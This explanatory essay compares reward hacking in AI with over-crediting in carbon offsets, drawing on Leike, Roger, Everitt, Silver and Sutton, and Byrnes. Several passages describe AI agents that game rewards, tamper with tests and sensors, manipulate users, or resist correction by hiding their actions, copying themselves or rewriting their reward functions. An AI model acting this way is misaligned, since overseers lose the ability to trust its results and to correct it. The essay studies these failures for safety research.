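# Do physically measured objectives resist specification gaming? Evidence from carbon accounting

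## Specification gaming and carbon accounting in brief

Specification gaming means scoring well on an objective as written while defeating its purpose. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the term for machine learning systems that score highly through behaviour their designers did not want, and many also call it reward hacking. One proposed remedy is the grounded reward, which designers compute from signals in the environment, such as a carbon dioxide reading, rather than from a person's advance judgement of an action. Carbon accounting, which counts greenhouse gas emissions and attaches money or legal duties to the count, has applied a similar idea to companies and governments for decades. Its record is therefore evidence on whether objectives that instruments can measure are harder to game.

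A machine learning system needs an objective, a mathematical expression that measures how well the system is doing. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, in small steps to improve the objective's value. In reinforcement learning, the system, called an agent, takes a series of actions in an environment, and the objective to be improved is the total reward it receives.

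When designers write down an objective, they usually end up with a simplified stand-in for what they want (Rudner and Toner, 2021, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*). This proxy is the quantity that the system's score depends on. For example, a website's owner who wants satisfied users may settle for counting the minutes they spend on the site. Rudner and Toner distinguish the "ideal specification" (what the designer wants), the "design specification" (the proxy the designer wrote) and the "revealed specification" (what the system actually does). In their example, the designer wants a robot to carry a mug across a room without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a misplaced mug. Only the robot's behaviour will show how much the designer left out of that formula.

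The standard example of specification gaming is an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained on the video game CoastRunners and described in 2016. Players understand the game as a boat race, but its score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a harbour, collecting points while its boat repeatedly caught fire, and never finished the race.

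*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the boat race to a small grid of squares. The agent has 100 steps to move around a track, one square at a time, and receives 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping off an arrow tile and back on earns the same 3 points as reaching the next arrow, so an agent that shuttles on one tile can collect as much reward as one that drives laps. A second score, which the agent never sees, measures what the designer cares about, which is clockwise motion minus anticlockwise motion. The shuttling agent scores zero on this measure. A specification problem exists wherever the reward the agent receives, R, differs from the hidden score, R*. The designer can write down both in a toy world, but the paper notes that outside it R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither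 the designer nor the agent can look it up.

### Three ways to earn an undeserved score

The boat exploited a badly chosen objective. The game worked correctly, and the points were valid under its rules. An undeserved score can also come from interfering with the computation of the reward or with the measurements it uses.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines terms for these cases. "Reward hacking" covers any bad behaviour that still sends a high reward to the training algorithm. It includes specification gaming in a narrow sense, where the behaviour is good according to the reward that the developers defined on paper, and reward tampering, where the reward on paper is low but the number that reaches the algorithm is high. The paper defines measurement tampering separately, as a system doing something bad and purposely interfering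 with several measurements at once so that the result looks good.

A programming task can illustrate all three. Suppose developers reward an AI system when its code passes a set of tests. The system might write code that works only on the tested cases, which exploits the objective. It might overwrite the stored reward value before the training algorithm reads it, which alters the computation. Or it might rewrite the tests so that any code passes, which alters the measurements.

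Another gridworld from Leike and colleagues tests what happens when an agent can alter its own measurements. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent. If the agent steps on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and every plant appears watered, though no plant has changed. Staying under the bucket yields the highest reward available, while the hidden score, which counts the plants that are actually watered, falls as they dry out. Leike and colleagues concede that the task may seem unfair to the agent. The reward alone does not distinguish the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once.

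Using several measurements makes this sort of deception harder, though not impossible. Roger and colleagues built a data set of short computer programs in which a "vault" starts with a diamond inside and a "robber" and a "protector" each take actions. Three checks then measure the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault and test whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the diamond is gone, but all three checks come back positive because a rock of equal hardness sits in its place and the protector has replaced the code behind the shine and description checks. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the diamond is still there.

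The boundaries between these categories shift with the wording of the objective. If the stated reward is "one point when a diamond appears to be in the vault", faking the appearance satisfies it and counts as specification gaming in the narrow sense. If the stated reward is "one point when a diamond is in the vault", the same act is reward tampering. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Leike and colleagues classify both the bucket and the boat as "reward gaming", and Roger and colleagues, in their introduction, call measurement tampering a type of specification gaming, using that term in the broad sense. For physical instruments, it also makes sense to drop Roger and colleagues' requirement of several measurements, since a chimney may have only one probe in it. Measurement tampering then means changing the readings so that they show a good result that did not happen. The distinction is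 worth keeping because the problems need different fixes. A better-written objective would have prevented the boat's behavior, but a designer who already rewards wet tomatoes and relies on the agent's eyesight needs a better way to measure whether the tomatoes are wet.

Animals and people also game specifications. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing litter to its handler. It hid litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, so that it could get many fish for one piece of litter. Economists study the human version as the principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives may differ from its own.

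### How carbon accounting works

Greenhouse gases differ in how much they warm the planet, so accountants convert them to a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. They multiply the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming caused by a tonne of that gas over a set period, usually a century, relative to the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide. For example, if a factory emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 tonnes of a gas with a global warming potential of 30, its total is 160 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. An emissions inventory lists such totals for a country, company or site over a year. Every inventory needs an accounting boundary, a rule that determines which emissions count towards an actor's total. A company might count only the emissions from its own chimneys, or also those from the power station that supplies its electricity.

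Governments and markets have attached rewards to these numbers in two main ways. Under a cap, a regulator fixes the total that a group of emitters may release and hands out or sells that many allowances, each good for one tonne. At the end of the period, every emitter must surrender enough allowances to cover what it actually emitted. A plant that holds 100 allowances and emits 80 tonnes can sell the other 20, and a plant that emits more than its allowances cover has to buy more.

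A carbon credit works from a comparison. It is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that a project has supposedly avoided, reduced or removed, and people call it an offset when the buyer uses it to compensate for emissions elsewhere. In simplified form the sum is

credits = baseline − project emissions − leakage

where the baseline is the emissions assumed to have occurred without the project, and leakage is any rise in emissions that the project causes outside its boundary. If a landfill would have released 50,000 tonnes, releases 12,000 once the operator installs gas-capture equipment, and causes 3,000 tonnes of extra emissions elsewhere, the project earns 35,000 credits. (These figures are invented too.) The project must also meet the condition of additionality, meaning that it would not have happened without the revenue from credits.

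The two systems are often linked, because some caps let emitters use credits instead of cutting their own emissions. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) gives an example in which Germany must cut 100 million tonnes and pays for a renewable energy plant in Cambodia that is expected to save 10 million. Germany then has to cut only 90 million at home. The atmosphere is no worse off if the plant really saves 10 million tonnes, but if it doesn't, Germany's extra 10 million tonnes are not offset. Over-crediting means issuing credits for more tonnes than were actually saved.

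Four parties handle a typical credit. A project developer designs and runs the project, calculating the tonnes by a published set of rules (a methodology). A verifier, usually a private auditing firm, checks the project's plans and later its results. A registry issues the credits and tracks who owns them, and in the voluntary market the same organisation often writes the rules. The buyer retires the credits, which takes them out of circulation so that no one else can claim the same tonnes. The developer generally hires the verifier that checks its project, as Romm and colleagues explain, and registries earn fees for each account and each credit issued.

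### The three main crediting systems

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set emission targets for developed countries and created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). The CDM let those countries meet part of their targets with credits from projects in developing countries, which had no targets. An international Executive Board supervised it. The CDM had issued more than 2,457 million credits by 19 November 2025, according to the United Nations climate body (UNFCCC, 2025). It is now closing. Requests for new credits ended on 30 June 2026, and its registry stops all transactions on 31 December. A successor under the Paris Agreement approved its first credits in February 2026, for a cooking project in Myanmar (Carbon Pulse, *UN approves first PACM credits issuance from Myanmar clean cooking project*, 2026).

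Joint Implementation, also a Kyoto programme, covered projects in countries that did have targets. For each credit it issued, the host had to cancel one of its own national allowances. In theory, a host that issued credits for emission cuts that never happened would have to make up the difference at home. However, the policy brief *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* notes that several countries had targets well above the emissions they expected. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Joint Implementation Supervisory Committee* (2016) gives a total of 871,893,629 credits, about 97 percent of them overseen only by the host government. Activity almost stopped after 2012.

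The voluntary carbon market serves buyers who are not legally required to offset their emissions, mostly companies that have promised to reach "net zero" or want to sell a product as carbon neutral. Private registries run the market. The four largest have issued 1.9 billion credits, according to Romm and colleagues. CarbonPlan (2026), a nonprofit that maintains a public database of offset projects, was tracking 2.6 billion credits in May 2026. The two counts have different dates and cover different registries.

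### What firms can stand in for

A company that sells carbon credits resembles a reinforcement learning agent in the ways that matter for gaming. Its payoff rises with a number that is supposed to describe something physical, while the people who set the rules want the physical outcome itself. Companies are also good at finding ways to raise the number. They employ engineers and lawyers, can try many projects and keep the profitable ones, and learn from one another. Romm and colleagues quote a former offset developer who complained that rule-writers forget "there are 1,000 smart people next door that will try to game them."

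The three failures apply fairly easily to carbon accounting. A developer who picks the most favorable baseline the rules permit has exploited the objective. An intruder who added credits to a registry account would alter the reward computation, and a plant operator who recalibrated a gas sensor to read low would alter the measurements.

Carbon accounting has also left extensive records. The CDM alone registered more than 7,800 projects and required documents at each stage, from the first design to the final certification. Researchers have had about twenty years to study them. When the parties to the Kyoto Protocol decided to end the mechanism, they asked for its registry data to be stored securely for at least 15 years after the registry closes. AI research has no comparable archive of capable agents pursuing a physical quantity for money while auditors check their work.

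Firms differ from AI systems, however. The people inside a firm generally know what a carbon rule is for, and some of them will object to a fraud or report it. Courts can fine the company and imprison its managers. A trained agent faces no such checks unless its developers build some equivalent. Training also uses reward to change the agent's parameters over a great many attempts, rather than only offering it as an incentive. As Leike and colleagues stress, the agent runs on a computer that is part of its own environment, so it may be able to alter the process that calculates its reward, whereas a factory can seldom alter a registry's ledger.

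Because of these differences, cases where companies gamed a physical measurement are more informative than cases where they didn't. If ordinary companies gamed a measurement with ordinary tools and despite the risk of prosecution, then it was open to gaming, and a capable AI system might well find the same opening. Companies that left a measurement alone may have done so because the instrument was sound, but they may equally have feared prosecution.

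## The argument for grounding AI objectives in physical measurements

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn from the consequences of their actions rather than from human opinions of those actions. Silver helped build the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver has since started a company, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Sutton has also started a lab, which will work on AI that learns in real time, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

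Silver and Sutton object to how developers train chatbots. A human rater reads the system's answer and marks it good or bad, or picks the best of several. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" because the rater decides before anyone has acted on the answer. A rater scores a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from somebody who had baked the cake and eaten it. Prejudgement also limits what the system can learn, because the system gets no reward for finding a strategy that raters undervalue, however well it would have worked.

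AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, is one of their examples of learning without that limit. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The program passed or failed each proof without relying on a human rater's judgment.

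This is mainly an argument about capability. Silver and Sutton want agents that can outdo their teachers, and resistance to gaming is a side issue for them. The rewards they propose include physical measurements, such as carbon dioxide levels and energy consumption, but also profits, exam results, "likes", readings from a materials simulator, and a user's report that a headache has eased. They suggest that a science agent with the goal of reducing global warming might earn reward according to observed carbon dioxide levels. It would study real-world observations over a long period, run simulations, and suggest experiments or interventions.

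### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent that pursues one fixed signal would make a poor general assistant. They sketch a two-level scheme in which the lower level maximises a reward that combines several signals from the environment, and the upper level uses feedback from the user to change the combination.

Suppose a user asks for help with fitness. A simple version of the reward might be

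reward = a × daily steps + b × hours of sleep − c × resting heart rate

where a, b and c are weights. (The formula is only an illustration. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network, which could combine the signals in more complicated ways.) The agent looks for advice that raises the total. If the user then complains of exhaustion, the upper level might lower the weight on steps and raise the weight on sleep, and the agent would adapt its advice to the new total. A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of learning from sensors.

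Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the scheme has safety risks. They write that an agent acting on its own for months gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They compare adjusting rewards to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They caution that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment."

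### Four premises behind a claim of immunity

A reader could easily take a stronger idea from the carbon dioxide example, namely that an objective measured by instruments leaves an agent little room to cheat. Silver and Sutton never claim this. It is still worth spelling out, because each step can be checked against cases. The argument needs four premises:

1. Nobody can flatter or persuade a physical signal.
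2. The reading follows the quantity that the instrument is supposed to measure.
3. The quantity follows the designer's aim.
4. The designer can separate the agent's own contribution from everything else that moves the quantity.

If all four steps hold, the agent can raise its reward only by doing more of what the designer wants, and it can game the objective only where a step holds imperfectly.

The argument is right that flattery can sway a human rater, who may prefer a confident, agreeable answer to a correct one, but cannot sway a gas analyser. But people usually affect a reading before it becomes a reward. They calibrate the analyser, discard readings that look like faults and fill the gaps. The premise is false wherever the party being scored can persuade one of these people. The two-level scheme also reintroduces the problem by giving the user, whom the agent might persuade, the final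 say over the reward.

A reading that improves while the quantity stays the same or gets worse would refute the second premise. The tomato-watering agent with a bucket on its head was a toy case of this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an agent as having an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event increases the reward the agent observes. The paper applies this definition both to the program that computes the reward and to the information fed into that program, which includes sensor readings. Under this definition, a physical sensor, like any other input, is safe only if the agent can reach neither the sensor nor anything between it and the reward program. Passing a calibration test is not enough, because the sensor must also stay accurate under conditions that an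 agent creates on purpose.

A real, correctly measured change in the quantity that leaves the aim unmet would refute the third premise. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* provides a mild example. The research network expects emissions from oil to fall by 1.9 percent in 2026, likely because of the energy shock from the Iran conflict. An agent rewarded for lower emissions would gain as much from a fuel shortage as from an equal cut achieved with solar panels. It might also replace coal with natural gas from leaky pipelines. Carbon dioxide emissions would fall, but enough escaped methane could cancel the benefit to the climate.

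The last premise fails if two histories produce the same readings although the agent helped in one and did nothing in the other. A designer who cannot tell these histories apart will sometimes reward the agent for improvements it did not cause. Worse, the agent can learn to seek out places where the readings were going to improve anyway.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes (2025) replied to Silver and Sutton within the month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents and, like Silver and Sutton, expects the most powerful future systems to be of this kind. He argues that their scheme would not make such systems do what users want. To show why, he asks how a very capable agent would maximise each signal they propose.

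If a wearable tracker counts the steps in the fitness example, the agent could take it from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. The agent could also drug the user to increase sleep, or force the user to exercise without end and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. Only the paint shaker produces a false reading. The drugged sleep and the forced exercise really happen, so a more accurate tracker would not prevent them. Byrnes's agent for learning Spanish could bribe or threaten whoever administers the exam, because an exam result depends on a person even though it counts as a grounded signal.

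In his view, user feedback does not solve the problem, because it becomes one more signal to maximise. An agent that scores well when people seem happy could pressure them into giving good feedback, or exploit flaws in how the system detects distress.

Byrnes then turns to the whole two-level scheme, which he reads as a small learning system inside the reward function. This system sets the weights on perhaps a hundred real-world signals according to what the user approves of. He calls the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a sophisticated method of choosing between them doesn't help if every one would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

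Byrnes does not prove that this conclusion holds in every case. He gives examples and offers to explain how an agent could game any reward function someone writes down. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found one. His examples assume a very powerful agent. A fitness app that can only send messages to a phone cannot force anyone onto a treadmill, and many settings of the weights would be harmless for it. The objection is strongest against the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton hope to build.

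Byrnes raises a further difficulty that would remain even if the measurement were flawless. Agents of this type choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which training corrects only after the agent has carried out a plan and received the actual reward. This is good enough for most plans, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function. Even when accurate instruments determine which actions earn reward, the agent may still learn to pursue something else.

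### Correcting the reward by trial and error

Silver and Sutton's best reply is that the reward does not have to be right at the start. They consider the thought experiment in which an AI system turns the whole Earth into paperclips because its designers asked for as many as possible. They argue that if the reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would change the objective long before that point. Silver makes the same case in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, and says that he does not "want to claim that we have the answers".

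Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today. Designers train the agent, see what it does, change the reward or the environment if the behaviour is wrong, and try again. The designers of the boat-racing agent, for instance, could have added waypoints around the course. He expects this process to fail once agents can plan well enough to foresee the correction and treat it as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide what it was doing until its designers could no longer switch it off.

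Everitt and colleagues describe hypothetical cases of this sort. In one, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. In another, an agent has to learn from its user which of two things to collect, rocks or diamonds, but it earns more if it rewrites the reward function and avoids being corrected. But the researchers are more hopeful than Byrnes. They set out design principles under which an agent has nothing to gain from either kind of tampering, however capable it becomes. If developers can apply those principles to real systems, the reply from trial and error becomes considerably stronger. The principles do not cover an agent that leaves the reward process alone and exploits a badly chosen reward, which the researchers treat as a separate problem.

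Correction also requires somebody to notice that something is wrong. People can tell when a fitness agent has exhausted them, but they can't feel whether a tonne of carbon dioxide stayed out of the atmosphere. Users of a climate agent would have to judge it by the same readings and reports that determine its reward, unless someone paid for an independent check. This weakness is more immediate than the one Byrnes stresses, because an agent doesn't have to be superhuman to exploit it.

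### The carbon dioxide agent

Suppose designers build the science agent and base its reward on the average global concentration of carbon dioxide. The lower the concentration at the end of the year, the higher the reward.

Scientists express the concentration in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. One ppm across the whole atmosphere corresponds to 2.124 billion tonnes of carbon. Each tonne of carbon makes 3.664 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so one ppm is about 7.8 billion tonnes of the gas. If the agent prevents a million tonnes of emissions, the global reading changes by

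1 million tonnes ÷ 7,800 million tonnes per ppm ≈ 0.00013 ppm

This ignores natural sinks, the land and oceans that absorb part of what people emit. Including them would make the change smaller still.

The Global Carbon Project puts the concentration for 2026 at 427.7 ppm, so the agent's work changes the reading by about one part in 3.3 million. The global average for 2024 had an uncertainty of 0.1 ppm, nearly 800 times the agent's effect. Averaging over more years would reduce the uncertainty slowly, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. The agent would need about 600,000 independent annual readings to bring the error down to the size of its effect.

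Other events would also outweigh the agent's contribution. The Global Carbon Project projects that total carbon dioxide emissions will rise from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026, an increase 500 times what the agent saved. The land sink weakened severely in 2023–24 during an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disturbs weather worldwide, and the researchers expect the powerful 2026 El Niño to have a significant impact too. The agent's reward would go down after an El Niño and up in a recession, whatever the agent did.

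Silver and Sutton have a possible answer to this. They want agents to build a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the effects of their actions. An agent with a good model could predict that closing a coal plant lowers the concentration, even if no instrument could detect the difference. But its behaviour would then depend on the model's estimate, and nobody could check that estimate against the measurement, so the reward for a contribution this small would not really be grounded in physical measurement.

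The great advantage of the global figure is that it is hard to fake. It combines readings from many stations in clean ocean air, and satellites provide a separate estimate of how fast the concentration is growing. To falsify it convincingly, an agent would have to alter many instruments, run by different people, in consistent ways. Corrupting the one data file that its reward program reads might be easier, but its designers could catch that by comparing the file with the published record.

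To reward a single agent, the designers need a measurement closer to it. If an agent running a power station cut its emissions from 5 million tonnes a year to 4 million (invented figures), a meter in the chimney would show the drop clearly. However, the agent, or people who work with it, would have access to the meter. The drop would also be hard to interpret without an accounting boundary and a baseline, which the meter does not supply. If the station merely generated less electricity and a neighbouring station burned more coal to make up for it, the atmosphere would not benefit, so the boundary has to include both stations. If a mild winter would have reduced demand anyway, the designers need the baseline to work out how much of the drop to credit to the agent.

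Designers therefore face a tradeoff between global and local measurements. A global total is very difficult to falsify but cannot show what one agent did. A local measurement can be tied to one agent, but it relies on an instrument that someone nearby could tamper with and on boundaries and baselines that people have to choose.

An objective could avoid the baseline by penalising the agent for every tonne emitted, much as an emissions cap does. That would suit an agent in charge of a power station, but Silver and Sutton's science agent doesn't control a source of emissions. It might propose a new recipe for cement, which manufacturers would then adopt or ignore. Its contribution is the difference between what those manufacturers emit and what they would have emitted without its advice, and only the first amount can be metered.

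## Which parts of a carbon credit are measured and which are inferred

Every carbon credit combines readings and records with numbers that nobody has measured. The formula for credits subtracts project emissions and leakage from baseline emissions, and it can use four kinds of number. A metered number comes from an instrument that records the whole quantity, such as a flow meter on a gas pipe. A sampled number comes from checking some of the cases, such as by surveying a few hundred households out of ten thousand. A rule-based number is a default value given in the methodology or the result of a standard calculation it sets out. A counterfactual number describes what would have happened without the project.

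Baseline emissions are always inferred, because they are the emissions that would have occurred without the project. They can therefore be wrong even when the meter readings used to calculate them are exact. A wind farm meters the electricity it sells, and the project's developers multiply this by the emissions per unit of electricity from the power stations that the farm is assumed to have displaced. A chemical plant that destroys a waste gas meters how much enters the incinerator, and its baseline is calculated on the assumption that the plant would otherwise have released that gas.

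Project emissions are the easiest term to measure. A factory can meter them, though a developer with stoves in ten thousand kitchens usually measures only a sample. Leakage happens outside the project, where the developer has no instruments, so developers usually follow a rule to estimate it. Four of the five main methodologies for cookstove projects let the developer take a flat 5 percent deduction, conduct a survey, or deduct nothing if leakage seems very low. The conversion to carbon dioxide equivalent also follows a rule, using global warming potentials from published tables.

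### A cookstove project, term by term

About 2.4 billion people cook with smoky solid fuels or kerosene. In a typical cookstove project, a developer gives households a stove that burns less wood than an open fire and claims credits for the wood they save. Leaving out leakage, the sum is roughly

credits = stoves × wood saved per stove × share in use × share of wood not regrown × emission factor

The fourth term accounts for regrowth. Regrowing trees reabsorb carbon dioxide, so burning wood adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere in the long run only if people harvest the wood faster than it regrows. The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released by burning a tonne of wood.

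The table works the sum twice for one year, with figures invented for illustration.

| Term | Kind of number | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves | Counted, from the developer's records | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wood saved per stove | Counterfactual, built from defaults, surveys and tests | 2 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| Share in use | Sampled, by household survey | 90% | 60% |
| Share of wood not regrown | Set by rule, or calculated with an approved tool | 0.9 | 0.4 |
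| Emission factor | Set by rule | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| **Credits** | | **27,540** | **4,080** |

None of the inflated figures looks absurd by itself, but the terms are multiplied together, so overstating three of them by factors of 2, 1.5 and 2.25 produces 6.75 times as many credits.

Now suppose the developer fits every stove with a meter and finds that only 60 percent are in use. The generous total falls to 18,360 credits, still 4.5 times the cautious one, because metering corrects the share of stoves in use but not the errors in the other terms.

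### Recalculating 51 stove projects

Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, checked how closely real projects resemble the generous column. They chose large projects from the 15 countries with the most cookstove credits and added ten smaller ones at random. The final sample of 51 projects in 25 countries covered 40 percent of the credits the voluntary market had issued under the five methodologies.

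The researchers first reproduced each project's own calculation from its published figures, dropping any project where this was not possible. They then recalculated the credits using values from independent research in place of the developer's inputs. Because several of the research values are ranges, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation).

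The projects had received 26.7 million credits, but the recalculation supported about 2.9 million. The projects were over-credited by a factor of 9.2 (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5).

Much of the gap came from surveys. According to the developers, households used 86 percent of the stoves and cooked 98 percent of their meals on them. Independent studies of similar projects found 58 and 52 percent. The developers also reported that households used the old stove alongside the new one for 2 percent of meals, while the independent studies found 68 percent.

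Under one CDM methodology, surveyors by default ask households only whether they used the new stove in the last week or month. A "yes" counts as full use for a crediting period of one to two years, with a discount if the household reports also using the old stove. The developer hires the surveyors, and people tend to give the answers they think surveyors want to hear. The credit is supposed to represent a physical quantity, but it depends partly on these self-reports.

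The share of wood not regrown caused the largest error. Developers' figures averaged three times the published estimates, and in one case were 16 times as high. Better estimates had been available for eight years, but every project used a higher default or a higher result from the CDM's calculation tool. Some developers also had records of fuel purchases but left them out of their calculations. Ignorance of the science is unlikely to explain this, since random mistakes would sometimes have reduced the developers' credits.

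One large error did reduce the number of credits developers received, and it came largely from a rule they could not change. An early agreement barred the CDM from crediting reduced deforestation, so its cookstove rules calculate the baseline as if households would otherwise have burned fossil fuels, which lowers it. Correcting only the emission factors would have increased the total number of credits.

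### How much the stove meters helped

Over-crediting was lower under methodologies that measured fuel more directly. Firewood stove projects were over-credited 23.5-fold under the CDM methodology that relied on surveys. They were over-credited 8.9-fold under a methodology from Gold Standard, a private registry, that requires kitchen performance tests, in which staff weigh a household's fuel over several days. Both averages are rough, with confidence intervals that reach down to zero. A newer Gold Standard methodology tracks every household's fuel through meters or sales records, and wood-pellet stove projects that used it were over-credited 1.5-fold.

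This is weaker support for meters than it appears, because the sample included only three pellet projects, none of which had yet received credits. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues used forecasts from the projects' design documents. They also did not correct the metered projects' figures for stove use, on the grounds that this methodology measures use directly. The factor of 1.5 is therefore an estimate of how much over-crediting would remain if the meters worked as intended.

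The remaining error came from the share of wood not regrown and from the rebound effect, neither of which the meters could measure. The rebound effect occurs when households cook more because the new stove makes cooking cheaper. The meter records how much fuel a household burns now, and the methodology estimates how much the old stove would have burned by assuming that the household would have cooked just as much on it.

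The researchers did not visit the 51 projects, so their recalculation replaced one set of estimates with a better one. A project with unusually enthusiastic users would look worse than it was. The researchers also left out additionality and leakage, and this omission probably made the average project look better.

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties. In a CDM-approved stove project in India, Aung and colleagues gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and kept the rest as a control group. They found no statistically significant difference in wood use between the groups, and 40 percent of the households with new stoves kept using their old ones. A trial this small could miss a modest saving, but its control group provided a measurement of wood use without the project, which is normally assumed when credits are calculated.

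In a published reply, *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting*, four cookstove specialists (Roth, Masera and colleagues, 2024) agreed that many projects over-credit and that the methodologies urgently need improvement. But they object to Gill-Wiehl and Kammen's proposal that the voluntary market fund only the cleanest stoves, many of which need a continuous supply of purchased fuel.

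### The offset achievement ratio

The same questions apply to other kinds of project. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) collected the studies that tried to answer them. Their searches returned 64,993 results, which they narrowed using software that ranked papers by likely relevance. They kept only studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the project or the same factory before crediting began. This left 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects and 51 studies of similar work that had not issued credits. They used the 51 only as background.

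For each project they calculated an offset achievement ratio:

ratio = A × I ÷ C

C is the number of credits issued. I is the cut in emissions, calculated as baseline emissions minus project emissions and leakage. A is an additionality factor between 0 and 1, where 0 means the project would have gone ahead anyway. For example, if a project received 100,000 credits, cut emissions by 60,000 tonnes and had an additionality factor of 0.5, its ratio would be 30 percent (again with invented figures).

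The researchers averaged the ratios within each project type, giving more weight to projects with more credits. The types they could assess had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued to date. They estimate that 812 million of these did not represent real emission reductions. The paper reports that less than 16 percent of the credits were real, although the rounded totals give slightly more than 16 percent.

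| Project type | Achievement ratio | Projects behind the ratio | Is the main quantity metered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68.3% | A few chemical plants | Yes |
| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | 48 | No |
| Destroying waste sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) | 16.4% | 2 | Yes |
| Cookstoves | 10.8% | 52 | Rarely |
| Wind power in China | 0% | 1,494 | Yes |
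| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% | 106 | No |

The ratios are less comparable than they look in the table. The wind study tested only additionality, and the chemical studies looked at baseline and project emissions but not at leakage. Where a study did not examine a possible source of error, its ratio is calculated as if that error were zero, which is why Probst and colleagues regard 812 million as a lower bound.

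The two zeros, however, mean that researchers found no statistically significant effect, which doesn't prove there was none. A few of those wind farms may have needed the money. The cookstove figure also provides little independent support for the ninefold estimate, because 51 of its 52 projects come from Gill-Wiehl's study. Gill-Wiehl and Haya also helped write the larger assessment.

Estimates for forest projects can depend heavily on which land is used for comparison. Two research teams evaluated the same 26 projects to prevent deforestation but used different methods to select similar land as a control. The average ratio was 10.5 percent in one team's results and 18.5 percent in the other's. Their estimates for individual projects were only moderately correlated (0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Neither team had credits to sell, so the disagreement reflects the difficulty of the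 problem rather than financial interest.

### A harsh verdict and its critics

In a 2025 review that draws on both of these studies, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi found that the most widely used offset programmes overestimate their effect on the climate, often by a factor of five to ten or more. They described many of the problems as "intractable" and noted that a buyer can test steel for strength but has no such test for a carbon credit. They recommended phasing out offsets by 2035, except those that remove carbon dioxide from the air and store it durably.

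In *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's press release about the review, Lezak says that "almost everything up until this point has failed". The review is slightly less negative and lists landfill gas capture and some clean cookstove projects among the exceptions, because developers could correct their over-crediting with better tools and conservative accounting. Instruments can record much of what matters in both types of project.

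Market participants complained that the review ignored recent progress and ranked climate solutions selectively, according to Carbon Pulse's *VCM stakeholders push back at controversial paper criticising offsetting* (2025). Verra, which runs the Verified Carbon Standard, was more specific about recent progress when it answered a different report. In *Response to Corporate Accountability Report on the Voluntary Carbon Market*, it said it had not yet issued credits under some of its most important new methodologies, including one for cookstoves. Verra also rejects one of the deforestation studies that Probst and colleagues used, and in *Beyond the Headlines* calls its conclusion "discredited". Verra earns fees from these credits, but the evidence on this point is mixed. The disputed study estimated that 8 percent of the credits were real, while another team estimated 42 percent for a partly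 overlapping set of projects. The higher figure would still mean that most of the credits were not real.

The complaint about old rules is partly fair, because studies of past credits cannot show how well a new methodology will work. Kenber and Axelsson (2026), in *The carbon credits debate is finally shifting*, write that integrity is "noticeably improving". Kenber, of the Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative, and Axelsson, of Oxford Net Zero, say they used to be on opposite sides of the debate.

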